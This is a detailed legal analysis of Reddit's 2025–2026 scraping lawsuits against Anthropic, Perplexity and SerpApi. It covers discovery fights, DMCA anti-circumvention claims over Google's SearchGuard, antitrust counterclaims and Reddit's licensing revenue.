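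In California, a court generally grants a permanent injunction only when money would not be an adequate remedy. Reddit's licensing business weakens its case for an injunction, because a company that sells access to its data at a known price will struggle to explain why money cannot make up for a lost sale. A copyright claim would have been more direct, because copyright law expressly lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies, but Reddit chose not to bring one.

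The deleted posts give Reddit a better argument. Paying Reddit would not help a person whose deleted post is still on Anthropic's servers, so a court could reasonably order Anthropic to find and remove such posts. But they would not justify withdrawing Claude unless Reddit could show that the model reveals them. Reddit's licensees presumably also have models trained on posts that were later deleted.

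The passage of time also makes a drastic order less likely, because Anthropic has already retired the Claude models it sold in 2023. Reddit would have to show that newer models learned from posts Anthropic obtained unlawfully, which it cannot do without Anthropic's training records. Even then, a judge would have to weigh the harm to Reddit against the harm to everyone who relies on Claude. It seems much more likely that Anthropic would have to delete the stored posts and keep them out of future models.

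Reddit has also asked for specific performance of the User Agreement. As Reddit describes it, that agreement does not require anyone to buy a licence, so a judge could not use it to make Anthropic buy one.

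## April to December 2026: the dispute over evidence

Most of the evidence Reddit needs is in Anthropic's files, and some of what Anthropic needs belongs to OpenAI. California allows discovery before a ruling on a demurrer, so the companies could fight over documents while Judge Kahn was still deciding whether Reddit's claims were valid.

Kahn heard the demurrer on 12 August. Under California's constitution, judges cannot collect their salary while a matter submitted to them has been undecided for more than 90 days, so he would ordinarily have ruled by about 10 November. A request for more briefing would have given him longer. The legal press had not reported a ruling by early December.

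His decision could greatly narrow the dispute over evidence. If the interference claim fails, Reddit will find it much harder to justify asking how Anthropic handles deleted posts. If only the trespass claim survives, Reddit will mainly need records of the crawler.

### What each side needs from the other

Reddit wants Anthropic's records of its datasets and crawlers. A good dataset record would list where the text came from, when Anthropic got it, how engineers filtered it and which models Anthropic trained on it. Reddit now relies on a 2021 paper about experimental models and on Claude's unreliable account of its own training, so such a record would be much better evidence.

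The evidence might not help Reddit on every claim. A record tracing the Reddit text in Claude's training data to the Pushshift archive would not support the trespass claim. A record of a direct crawl in August 2024 would be much more damaging to Anthropic, because the company had said by then that Reddit was on its block list.

The crawler records could also show how many pages Anthropic received in the alleged 100,000 visits. Web servers and crawlers commonly log the time of each request, the page requested and a numerical response code. Code 200 means the server returned the page, 403 that it refused, and 429 that the visitor had made too many requests. The companies could count the pages received by matching their logs line by line.

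Logs are less useful for showing why a crawler behaved as it did. Reddit alleges that Anthropic got around limits on how many requests one IP address could make, according to The Decoder. A large crawler normally runs on many machines, so requests from many addresses don't prove that anyone meant to evade the limits. Reddit would need engineers' messages or the history of the crawler's settings to prove intent. Those documents might also show whether the statement about the block list was true, mistaken or a lie.

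Some of the older records may no longer exist, since companies routinely delete logs to save space. The California Court of Appeal held in *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023) that the duty to preserve evidence begins when a lawsuit is probable, not just a remote possibility. Anthropic had reason to expect a dispute from July 2024, when Huffman criticised it by name, but Reddit would struggle to show that Anthropic should have kept every crawler log from 2021.

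Anthropic wants evidence about Reddit's losses and about how Reddit's licensees behave. Server and billing records would show whether Anthropic's bots slowed the site or cost Reddit more than a few dollars. Reddit's negotiations with Google, OpenAI and smaller customers would show what Reddit charges for, what it gives away to close a deal, and perhaps what it would have accepted from Anthropic.

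The behaviour of licensees matters because Reddit presents its licences as the way to protect people who delete posts. Records from the Compliance API, the feed that reports deletions, could show how often licensees check it and whether Reddit acts when they fall behind. If Reddit never monitored licensees' compliance, Anthropic could argue that the promise to users already gave them little protection. Reddit could still answer that a flawed system for removing posts is better than none.

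### The protective order

Before companies exchange documents like these, they normally agree on a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and how they may use it. Reddit and Anthropic disagreed about access for Reddit's in-house lawyers, limits on academic experts, whether to treat dataset names like source code, and whether a side has to disclose that it searches its documents automatically.

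#### In-house lawyers

Reddit has reason to want its in-house lawyers to see the evidence. They instruct the outside law firm, know how Reddit's systems work and have to advise the company on any settlement. Reddit has said it would rather settle, but it would struggle to judge an offer if the only people who had read Anthropic's training records could not tell it what was in them.

Disclosing evidence to Reddit is risky for Anthropic because Reddit sells data. If a Reddit lawyer learned that Claude performed much worse without Reddit text, or that Anthropic paid another website $30 million a year, the lawyer would still know it if they later helped price a licence for Anthropic or one of its rivals, even if they had promised to keep it secret.

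The Ninth Circuit accepted this concern in *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec* (1992), when it upheld an order that kept Symantec's trade secrets from Brown Bag's in-house lawyer, who advised his employer on contracts and marketing, among other things. The federal court in northern California publishes a model order that offers a compromise by allowing access for named in-house lawyers who take no part in competitive decisions. Kahn does not have to follow the decision or the model order, but the compromise seems sensible here if Reddit has litigation lawyers who stay out of licensing.

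#### Academic experts

Few people can read a large developer's training records and explain them to a jury, and many of them work for AI companies, so Reddit would likely look to universities for an expert. But academics publish, consult for companies and build their own tools, and Anthropic could reasonably worry that an expert who had studied its methods for Reddit would unintentionally use them in later research.

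A federal case in the same city shows that a court can bar a party's chosen expert from seeing confidential evidence. Artists suing the image-generation company Stability AI and others wanted help from Dr. Zhao, an academic who had released tools meant to disrupt such companies' products. A magistrate judge treated Zhao as a competitor and barred him from seeing highly confidential material. Judge William Orrick let that decision stand in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025). Zhao could still testify, and Orrick told the parties to discuss a new schedule if the artists needed another expert.

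That ruling supports excluding a particular researcher whose work threatens the company, but it is a poor basis for restricting academics in general. A professor who studies how models memorise text is not a competitor of Anthropic in the ordinary sense. If the order excluded everyone who publishes on language models, Reddit would have to rely on experts who know less about them. Under a narrower rule, Reddit would name each expert in advance and Anthropic could object with reasons.

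#### Dataset names

Lawyers usually handle source code more strictly than any other evidence. The other side's experts read it in a supervised room, on a computer with no internet connection, and may print only a limited number of pages. Giving dataset names the same protection would complicate routine work. A lawyer who wanted to ask a witness about a dataset might have to arrange special handling for a document only because it names the dataset.

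Dataset names can reveal a lot, though. In the authors' case against Anthropic, the names of the pirated collections, including Books3 and Library Genesis, showed where the books came from. A full list of Anthropic's datasets would similarly reveal much about how it trains Claude, including suppliers that rivals might approach. Other websites might also learn from it whom to sue, which is a less sympathetic reason for secrecy.

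Reddit has the stronger argument about datasets that contain its own posts. Anthropic's researchers publicly named Reddit among their sources in 2021, so sources of this kind have not always been secret. Reddit also needs the datasets' names to request the right records. A court could let Reddit's lawyers use those names under ordinary confidentiality rules and keep the rest of the list under stricter ones.

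#### Automated document search

Each company presumably has far more emails and chat messages than lawyers can read, so both have reason to let software pick out the relevant ones. The software misses some relevant documents, and the other side cannot see them.

Suppose Anthropic searched a million messages, of which 10,000 were relevant. If the software selected 12,000, including 8,000 of the relevant ones, it would have missed 2,000 among the 988,000 it rejected. Reddit would receive thousands of documents and have no way of knowing that others were missing. If it knew about the software, it could ask for a random sample of the rejected messages. A sample of 2,000 would contain about four relevant ones on average, enough to estimate roughly how many the search had missed.

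The argument against disclosing a search method is that courts do not usually make lawyers explain how they look for documents, and their choices can reveal their strategy. Disclosure also makes a second lawsuit about the search more likely. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn told the plaintiffs that it planned to review documents with Relativity aiR, a generative AI product, and they challenged the plan on several grounds. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler rejected the challenges on 30 June 2026, according to *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools* (Davies, Wenzel and Guruli, 2026).

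That decision should reassure a company that wants to use such software, but it is less helpful to one that wants to hide the software, because LinkedIn had disclosed its plan. Telling the other side which kind of tool it uses does a company little harm, and most of the legitimate reasons for secrecy apply to the detailed instructions that lawyers give the tool.

### Anthropic's subpoena to OpenAI

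Anthropic also served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, with 34 requests on OpenAI, which is not a party to the case. On 21 September 2026 Anthropic asked the court to make OpenAI comply with 25 of them. Those 25 cover how OpenAI handles deleted posts, how it used Reddit data before it had a licence, and what the data is worth.

The requests about deletion are relevant to the interference claim, which depends on Reddit's privacy promises to its users. If OpenAI erases a deleted post from its stored data within a day, Reddit can cite that as an example of what Anthropic should have done. If OpenAI takes six months, or keeps selling models trained on the post, Anthropic can argue that users would have had much the same problem even if Anthropic had signed a licence.

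That evidence would also matter for an injunction, because a judge would hesitate to make Anthropic do more about deleted posts than Reddit requires of a paying customer.

OpenAI's use of Reddit before May 2024 is relevant to what a licence would have been worth then. For GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI's researchers collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma. These were mostly other people's pages rather than Reddit comments, but OpenAI was already benefiting from Reddit's votes five years before the two companies announced a deal. If OpenAI also trained on comments, and Reddit knew and did not object, Anthropic could argue that nobody paid for such use at the time.

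Reddit can reasonably reply that tolerating one trespasser does not oblige it to tolerate another. It could also say that OpenAI eventually paid and Anthropic did not. But OpenAI's deal may have settled any past complaint as well as bought future access. If part of the price was for that settlement, the annual fee overstates what a developer would pay for data alone.

The requests about value bear on the largest sum in the case. Reddit treats its licences as proof of what Anthropic should have paid, but OpenAI's deal covered live access and other benefits as well as training. Suppose OpenAI pays $70 million a year, the unconfirmed figure TechSpot reported, and internally values live access at $50 million, training at $10 million and the other benefits at $10 million. If Anthropic only trained on Reddit's text, charging it the full price would be seven times too much. The records could also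 hurt Anthropic, for example if they showed that OpenAI's engineers had found that removing Reddit's text made its models markedly worse.

#### Why OpenAI might not have to comply

Anthropic filed the motion because OpenAI had not voluntarily handed over what Anthropic wanted. Under California law, an outsider to a lawsuit can raise some strong objections to such demands. In *Calcor Space Facility v. Superior Court* (1997), a company had demanded practically everything an outside manufacturer had about gun mounts, going back almost ten years. The Court of Appeal rejected the demand as far too broad and said that the concern about burdens is even greater for outsiders.

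OpenAI can also object that Anthropic should ask Reddit first, since Reddit has its own copy of the licence, knows what OpenAI paid and runs the deletion feed. The objection is strong for the contract and the price. But Reddit may not know what happens inside OpenAI after a deletion notice arrives, so the objection is weak for evidence about that.

The most serious difficulty is that Anthropic and OpenAI compete directly, so OpenAI would be giving its closest rival information about how it gets and values training data. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), people suing over a car accident wanted the formula for a tyre's rubber. The Court of Appeal held that they had to show that they needed this trade secret to prove their case, not just that it would be useful. By that standard, Anthropic has a good claim to records about Reddit data, but not to OpenAI's wider training methods.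 Anthropic's in-house lawyers would probably not be allowed to see the documents, for much the same reasons that Anthropic can give for excluding Reddit's in-house lawyers.

Anthropic had recently faced such a request itself, when authors and publishers in three copyright cases against Meta subpoenaed it and OpenAI for evidence about torrenting, licensing and the market for books. A federal magistrate judge denied the request on 10 September 2026, eleven days before Anthropic's own motion, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026).

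The comparison only partly hurts Anthropic. Meta had argued that uploading pirated books was an unavoidable side effect of downloading them by BitTorrent, a system in which users send files to one another. The plaintiffs wanted to test that claim by learning how other developers had downloaded books this way, as Van der Sar explained in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. OpenAI had no part in Meta's downloads, but it signed a contract with Reddit, and Reddit relies on that contract to show what Anthropic owes. California also allows discovery into anything relevant to the subject of a case, a broader rule than the federal one. A court could fairly order OpenAI to answer a narrower set of requests than the 25.

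### The referee

On 1 October the court sent three discovery motions to a referee. Referees in California are often retired judges, and the parties usually pay them. Judges use them for disputes that would otherwise take up too much court time, and a referee who has learned how training records work can deal with later disagreements faster.

The referee's power depends on whether the parties agreed to the appointment. If they did, they can let the referee's decision stand as the court's. If the court appointed the referee without their consent, the referee only recommends an outcome, the parties have ten days to object, and the judge decides. In that case, a company that wants to delay handing over documents gets a second chance to argue.

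The court had scheduled a hearing on the OpenAI subpoena for 12 November. By early December, no outcome, trial date or new settlement talks had become public.

Discovery gives both companies reasons to settle. Settling would let Anthropic avoid showing Reddit its training records, and it would let Reddit spare a major customer from explaining its business to a competitor. Either company might still prefer to wait for Kahn's ruling on the demurrer, because the ruling could change the value of the case far more than any document produced so far.

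California generally requires a plaintiff to bring a case to trial within five years of filing it. The nine months the case spent in federal court probably do not count, which would give Reddit until about March 2031.

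## October 2025 to November 2026: the suit against search scrapers and Perplexity

Reddit's second scraping lawsuit has moved faster than its case against Anthropic. On 22 October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three sellers of scraping tools in federal court in Manhattan. The sellers are SerpApi, from Texas; Oxylabs, from Lithuania; and AWMProxy, which Reddit described as a web domain that a Russian entity once ran in connection with a criminal network of hijacked computers. On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case go forward.

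Reddit alleges that the defendants took its users' words from Google's results pages without visiting Reddit. Its lawyers compared the scraping firms to would-be bank robbers who cannot get into the vault and break into the armoured truck instead. Reddit is not relying on the contract theory it uses against Anthropic.

### The alleged scraping of Google

Reddit alleges that all three firms disguise their programs as human users to get past SearchGuard, Google's barrier against automated searches. SerpApi, one of the three, told customers that they "don't need to care" about Google blocking them, and its website listed Perplexity as a customer.

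Reddit subpoenaed Google to find out how much the firms had taken. Google's figures cover 1 to 13 July 2025 and count search results pages that contained Reddit content. SerpApi fetched 1.84 billion of them, Oxylabs 781 million and AWMProxy 482 million. The total is 3.1 billion, although Reddit's lawyers wrote "almost three billion" elsewhere in the complaint.

These figures are good evidence that the scraping was enormous, if Google attributed the visits correctly. They are weaker evidence of how much Reddit text the firms took, because a results page with one Reddit link counts as much as one full of Reddit threads. They also don't measure how many of the searches were for Perplexity. SerpApi's other customers include Morgan Stanley and the United Nations, and Reddit's complaint cites an article in The Information whose headline lists ChatGPT among the products that use SerpApi. Reddit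 did not sue OpenAI, which pays it for a licence.

### The test post and the rise in citations

To link Perplexity to the scraping, Reddit created a test post that it says only Google's crawler could reach and that appeared nowhere else on the internet. Within hours, Perplexity's answer engine was producing the post's contents.

If Reddit set the test up properly, it is strong evidence that Perplexity was getting Reddit text that came through Google. It does not show who took the text from Google. Reddit allows in its complaint that it was Perplexity, one of the other defendants or both, and a scraping firm that Reddit did not sue could also have supplied it. Perplexity argued that the proper inference was that it got the post from a co-defendant. Because the test used only one post, it also cannot show how often this happens.

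Reddit also cites as evidence a warning letter it sent Perplexity in May 2024. The letter told Perplexity to stop scraping and to stop using Reddit content commercially, however Perplexity had obtained it. Perplexity replied that it was not training models on Reddit content and would respect Reddit's robots.txt file. Reddit says Perplexity's citations of Reddit then rose forty-fold.

The forty-fold figure comes from an April 2025 blog post by Xfunnel, an outside company. Its author wondered whether Reddit and Perplexity had signed a deal. The figure suggests that Perplexity relied on Reddit much more after the letter than before it, which makes it harder for Perplexity to say that it meant to leave Reddit alone. But citations are links in Perplexity's answers, and counting them does not show how Perplexity found the pages. Perplexity could have kept its promise about robots.txt by never crawling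 Reddit and buying Google's results instead.

The dates are also a problem for Reddit. Google introduced SearchGuard in January 2025, eight months after the letter and three months before the blog post. Much of the rise may therefore have happened before there was a SearchGuard to bypass. *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Reddit's lawyer conceded at a hearing that Reddit was not alleging claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act "in the 2024 time period".

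### How the anti-circumvention claim works

Congress passed section 1201 of that Act so that copyright owners could sell films, music and books online behind digital locks. The section is separate from ordinary copyright law, so someone who breaks the encryption on a DVD can violate it even without making an unlawful copy of the film. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind Engelmayer, upheld an order under section 1201 against a website that had published a program for decrypting DVDs.

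Reddit has to fit a search results page into this scheme. One of its examples is a thread about New York jazz clubs. In a snippet Google displayed, a user called the Village Vanguard "the most legendary club in NYC" and "hallowed ground", and picked out classic albums recorded there.

Reddit first needs a copyrighted work. A bare address would not qualify, but Reddit argued that the jazz snippet does, because its author chose what to mention and how to word it.

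Reddit must then show that a technical measure "effectively controls access" to the work. Under the Act, a measure does this if it ordinarily requires a visitor to supply information, or go through a process, "with the authority of the copyright owner". Reddit says that SearchGuard meets this definition by testing each search before Google shows any results. Reddit must also show that the defendants avoided or bypassed the measure without the copyright owner's authority, and that the violation injured Reddit.

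The Act separately forbids selling tools or services designed to get past such measures, so SerpApi faces claims that it gets past them itself and that it sells tools or services for doing so.

### Google's barrier and the users' copyrights

Reddit neither built nor runs SearchGuard, and it did not write the jazz post. In its amended complaint of February 2026, Reddit put more weight on works it had written itself, such as its Public Content Policy, which SerpApi's tool had returned in the results of a search. In a motion to dismiss, SerpApi (2026) answered that users own more than 99.99% of the site's content, and accused Reddit of wanting to be "the toll collector" for words it does not own.

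SerpApi also argued that SearchGuard does not control access to Google's results, because anyone with a browser can read them without a password. It relied on *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), in which a printer company claimed that a chip in its toner cartridges protected the software in its printers. The Sixth Circuit rejected the claim because anyone who bought a printer could read the software directly, and it compared the chip to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

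Reddit replied that SearchGuard checks everyone and that most people pass without noticing, much as some travellers get through airport security quickly. It added that, by SerpApi's reasoning, an e-book would lose its protection if a library had the same title on the shelf. The e-book comparison is slightly off, since SerpApi was talking about the same results page, not another copy of it. The airport comparison is better, because a barrier can admit nearly every human and still keep out the visitors it was built to stop.

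The hardest question is whether SearchGuard operates with the copyright owners' authority. Those owners are mostly Reddit's users, who probably don't know SearchGuard exists. Perplexity argued that Reddit had no say in how SearchGuard works or whom it lets through. Reddit answered that a novelist who licenses an e-book to a retailer does not have to approve the retailer's security software. It said that users let Reddit license and protect their posts, and that Reddit's contract in turn requires Google to follow Reddit's policies.

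The first link in that chain is the weaker one. Under Reddit's Privacy Policy, users who post direct Reddit to share their posts "publicly and freely", and the posts may appear in search results or a chatbot's answers. Reddit pointed to another passage, about protecting users' information from unauthorised access, but SerpApi noted that the examples in it are encrypted connections and limits on which employees can see private data. A user could reasonably read the whole policy without realising that it authorised anyone to keep programs away from public posts.

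Reddit's Public Content Policy helps the company more. In it, Reddit tells users that it will license their posts only with "meaningful protections", including knowing who is accessing the content and why.

In January 2026 Perplexity also complained of a "daisy chain" of steps between itself and any wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). It argued that merely buying scraped data does not circumvent anything, and that the Act does not make one company liable for another's circumvention. Reddit said that Perplexity did more than buy the data, because it used SerpApi's tools to decide when and how the circumvention would happen.

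### Masnick's criticism

Mike Masnick criticized the suit on Techdirt two days after Reddit filed it. He wrote that SerpApi and similar firms had in effect built unofficial APIs for Google's results, and that an open web has to let people build programs on top of other services. He added that sites can usually deal with abusive programs by technical means. He also thought it odd to sue Perplexity for finding Reddit threads and linking to them, which is what a search engine does. He warned that a win for Reddit on its legal theory would break search engines and archives.

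His concern is clearest with a more sympathetic user than Perplexity. Some researchers use SerpApi's tool to study misinformation, according to SerpApi's *Reddit promised its users an open internet*. Suppose one of them runs 10,000 health searches to measure how often Google shows people bad advice, and publishes only the percentages. Even if that is fair use, it could still be circumvention under Reddit's theory, because the tool got past SearchGuard and some of the results contained copyrighted text. The Act's exemptions are narrow, and few would clearly cover this research.

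Masnick's prediction about search engines seems overstated. A conventional search engine crawls sites that allow it, and Reddit's theory applies only to programs that get past a working barrier. The court held in *Ziff Davis* that a robots.txt file is not such a barrier. But a site can easily add a CAPTCHA, and nearly every web page contains some original writing, so many website owners could make the theory apply to their sites.

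SerpApi made the same point on constitutional grounds, saying in a public statement that the First Amendment supports a right "to access, share, and build upon publicly available information". That argument will be hard to win in New York because in *Corley* the Second Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge to the anti-circumvention rules. It is more persuasive as a reason for Congress to change the law.

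### The ruling of 31 July 2026

Engelmayer had to assume that Reddit's factual allegations were true, and on that basis he let the main claims against both SerpApi and Perplexity proceed. The table is based on Loeb & Loeb's summary.

| Claim | Defendant | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past an access control, section 1201(a)(1)(A) | SerpApi and Perplexity | Survived | SearchGuard plausibly controls access, and both companies plausibly got past it |
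| Selling a tool for getting past an access control, section 1201(a)(2) | SerpApi | Survived | SerpApi did not dispute that it designed or marketed the tool for this |
| Selling a tool for getting past a copying control, section 1201(b) | SerpApi | Dismissed | SearchGuard limits who sees the results, not what they do with them |
| Unfair competition | SerpApi and Perplexity | Dismissed | Copyright law displaces it |
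| Unjust enrichment | SerpApi and Perplexity | Dismissed | Copyright law displaces it |
| Civil conspiracy | SerpApi and Perplexity | Survived | An agreement to circumvent is different in kind from copying |

SerpApi had argued that search snippets are too short for copyright protection. Engelmayer replied that the rule against protecting short phrases covers things like names, titles and slogans, usually of one to four words. Some snippets run to several sentences and are plausibly creative enough to qualify, and he did not have to decide which ones.

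The judge accepted that Reddit had plausibly been injured through lost profits, because SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's reason to buy a licence. Reddit's licences to Google and OpenAI were useful evidence that AI companies pay for this material. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) quoted him as writing that Reddit "epitomizes" the online marketplace for copyrighted works that Congress wanted to promote.

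Engelmayer also accepted Reddit's chain of permission, holding that a copyright owner's general authorisation to control access is enough and that the owner does not have to approve the particular barrier. He reasoned that rewriting a licence whenever a company changed its security would be impractical, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Pixel Envy's *SerpApi's Motion to Dismiss Reddit Lawsuit Fails*. Without that holding, Reddit's claim would have been at risk, because its deal with Google predates SearchGuard by about a year.

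Perplexity lost because Reddit alleged that Perplexity set the terms of the searches and ran "the actual queries itself". Engelmayer treated Perplexity as a user of a circumvention tool, so he did not need to hold it responsible for SerpApi's conduct. A developer that buys a finished collection of scraped text and never uses the tool might therefore avoid liability. That option is less useful to an answer engine, which needs results within seconds of a user's question.

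He did not decide whether circumvention is unlawful when it has no connection to copyright infringement, a question on which federal appeals courts disagree. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a maker of garage door openers sued a company that sold a compatible remote control. The Federal Circuit ruled against the maker, partly because customers who opened their own garages were not infringing any copyright. The Ninth Circuit has since held that no such connection is necessary. Engelmayer said that Reddit's allegations would satisfy either rule. The misinformation researcher would do much better under the Federal Circuit's rule.

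#### What the surviving claims could cost

The Act lets a successful plaintiff choose fixed damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention instead of proving its losses. If each of the 1.84 billion pages that Google attributed to SerpApi were a separate act, the minimum for thirteen days would be about $368 billion. No court is likely to award near that much, and a judge could count the acts differently or leave out pages without copyrighted text. Still, the statute is much more threatening than the claims against Anthropic. The 100,000 visits in the California case may have cost Reddit about $10 to serve, but damages of $200 for each would total $20 million.

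Reddit also wants a permanent injunction and a ban on using or selling the data already scraped, according to Search Engine Land's *Reddit sues Perplexity, SerpApi over scraping Google Search data*. The ban might matter more to Perplexity than the money, since Reddit is one of its main sources.

#### What Reddit still has to prove

Reddit's permission argument depends on an unpublished contract with Google. Reddit will probably have to produce it in discovery, and SerpApi can then check whether it covers search results. Google has said that the deal did not change how it used Reddit pages that anyone could crawl. Search snippets traditionally come from such pages, so SerpApi could argue that they fall outside the licence. Reddit can answer that since July 2024 it has asked crawlers without an agreement to stay away, so Google now crawls the site under terms Reddit agreed to.

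### Google's own suit against SerpApi

Google, which built SearchGuard, had less success in court than Reddit with claims based on it. Google sued SerpApi in federal court in California on 19 December 2025, also under section 1201, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case on 20 July 2026, eleven days before Engelmayer's decision.

She divided the results into two groups, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. Some results contain no copyrighted material. Section 1201 protects only copyrighted works, so SearchGuard cannot be an access control for those results, and she dismissed that part of the case for good. Others include a copyrighted item, such as a licensed photograph in one of Google's information boxes, called Knowledge Panels. For those, Google had failed to show that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard to protect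 their work, and she gave it 21 days to try again.

Engelmayer wrote that her decision was "not to the contrary" of his. Google had said only that it had licences to display copyrighted content, whereas Reddit had described what its licence required, including limits on how partners may use its data and a duty to protect the data from unauthorised access. On the question of authority, this difference explains most of the gap between the two results.

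The rulings are harder to reconcile on snippets. In its account of the California decision, The Next Web's *Google scraped the web to build itself* classed both snippets and web addresses as plain results, whereas Engelmayer thought some snippets were plausibly copyrighted. The two companies may have made different allegations about snippets. Neither ruling binds the other judge, and an appeals court may eventually have to decide.

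For now, the wording of licences matters a great deal. Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* advised that companies that document their partners' duties and their authority to use protective technology may be in a stronger position to sue. Other websites will presumably copy Reddit's terms.

That would make it hard for scrapers to tell which search results such a contract covers. A single results page might contain a Reddit snippet that is covered, a snippet from a personal blog that is not, and a train timetable that nobody owns. All three sit behind the same barrier, and the contract that distinguishes them is secret.

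Southern (2026) reported on 12 August, in *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*, that Google had accepted the judge's invitation to refile and had added details of its licences. On 24 August, SerpApi asked the court to end the case permanently.

### The antitrust counterclaims

On 28 August 2026 SerpApi answered Reddit's complaint and filed counterclaims. Its 63-page filing includes two claims under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the federal law against monopolisation, and four requests for the court to declare SerpApi's rights. SerpApi is seeking an injunction and triple damages, which successful antitrust plaintiffs receive automatically.

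SerpApi's main factual allegation is that Reddit gives Google a robots.txt file that permits crawling and gives everyone else one that forbids it. The evidence, which Rijo reported, comes from a test on 4 July 2024, three days after Reddit changed the file. A managing director at the consultancy Merj used one of Google's testing tools to see what Google's crawler received, and found a version that still allowed indexing. SerpApi names Bing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant as search engines that lost access to new threads. It quotes Mojeek's chief executive as saying Reddit was "killing everything for search but Google".

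SerpApi also points out that Reddit shut out these search engines six months before SearchGuard existed, and argues that the motive must have been commercial. The timing is weak evidence of that, because SearchGuard was Google's project and Reddit could have wanted to protect its users' posts whether or not Google had a barrier ready. Reddit's treatment of the Internet Archive supports SerpApi better. Reddit promised in June 2024 to keep letting the Archive crawl the site, then allegedly cut it off in August 2025. The Archive is no threat to Google's search business, though Reddit may have feared that scrapers would collect its posts from the Archive's copies.

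#### Which market?

To win under section 2, SerpApi must define a market, show that Reddit has monopoly power in it or is dangerously close to having it, and show that Reddit got or kept that power by excluding rivals unfairly. SerpApi accuses Reddit of monopolising users' content, according to MLex's *SerpApi accuses Reddit of monopolizing users' content in US case* (2026). Its public statement made a slightly different complaint, that SerpApi was building its own search engine and Reddit's "exclusive agreement with Google" stopped it from competing fairly.

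If the market consists only of Reddit posts, Reddit controls all of it, but every company controls the market for its own product, and courts rarely accept a market limited to one brand. A market for online discussion would include Facebook groups, Stack Exchange, Discord and many smaller forums, so SerpApi would have to show that nothing else is a good substitute for Reddit. The prices AI developers pay for Reddit's data might help it do so.

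If the market is search, Google has the monopoly. A federal judge found in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in general search. That finding makes SerpApi's account more plausible, because losing access to Reddit would make it harder for a small search engine to challenge Google. But SerpApi brought these counterclaims against Reddit, and helping Google keep its monopoly would not make Reddit a monopolist.

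US antitrust law also generally lets even a dominant company choose its customers, as the Supreme Court stressed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). An exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint ticket it had long offered with the owner of the fourth. SerpApi can argue that Reddit likewise ended an arrangement that had worked for years, in which search engines crawled the site for free and sent it readers. But the ski company gave up profitable sales to cut off a direct rival, while Reddit began charging for something it had given away.

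SerpApi would also have to show that the exclusion harmed its own business. It was selling other companies' search results in July 2024, and courts expect a would-be competitor to have taken serious steps towards entering the market. Bing or Mojeek would be a more convincing plaintiff.

#### Reddit's position

Reddit had made no detailed public reply to the counterclaims by early December 2026. Federal rules normally give a company 21 days to respond, though courts often extend that. Reddit will presumably repeat its 2024 explanation that some search engines would not make enforceable promises about AI. It can also point out that OpenAI has a licence, so Google is not the only company with access.

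That defence would be stronger if Reddit could show that it offered other search engines reasonable terms and that they refused. The counterclaims let SerpApi request records of those negotiations in discovery. SerpApi may value this as much as the damages, since Reddit will not want competitors and customers to see what it offered to whom.

In one of its requests for a declaration, SerpApi asks the court to rule that Reddit has no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for anything before January 2025. Reddit's lawyer has already conceded most of that. This request may be more useful to SerpApi than the antitrust claims.

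### The case since August

Oxylabs and AWMProxy have played little part in the litigation. SerpApi told the court in March 2026 that Reddit had not yet served two of the defendants, and Engelmayer's July ruling dealt only with SerpApi and Perplexity. Suing Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company, takes time, and it may be hard to find anyone who will respond on AWMProxy's behalf. By Google's count, Oxylabs and AWMProxy fetched about 40% of the 3.1 billion pages, so a win against SerpApi alone would not address much of the alleged scraping.

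In the latest reported dispute, Perplexity dropped its plan to have the law firm Proskauer Rose defend it after Reddit objected that the firm had previously represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

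## 2025 to 2026: licence income and the dispute with Google

AI companies do pay Reddit for its users' posts, and Reddit cites its licences as evidence of this in both lawsuits. But by the third quarter of 2026, advertisers were paying Reddit almost eighteen times as much as all its other customers combined. Google matters to both the licensing and advertising businesses because it buys Reddit's data and sends Reddit many of the visitors who see the site's advertisements.

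### How much the licences bring in

Reddit does not publish its licensing revenue. The closest figure in its accounts is "other revenue", which covers everything except advertising. The table rounds Reddit's quarterly results to the nearest million dollars. The entries for the first quarter of 2026 are estimates based on the growth rates and advertising revenue in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026).

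| Quarter | Other revenue ($ million) | Total revenue ($ million) | Other revenue as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 20 | 243 | 8.4% |
| Q2 2024 | 28 | 281 | 10.0% |
| Q3 2024 | 33 | 348 | 9.5% |
| Q4 2024 | 33 | 428 | 7.8% |
| Q1 2025 | 34 | 392 | 8.6% |
| Q2 2025 | 35 | 500 | 7.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 36 | 585 | 6.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 36 | 726 | 5.0% |
| Q1 2026 | about 38 | about 663 | 5.7% |
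| Q2 2026 | 43 | 805 | 5.3% |
| Q3 2026 | 48 | 895 | 5.4% |

Other revenue has more than doubled since early 2024, but advertising has nearly quadrupled, so the share has fallen.

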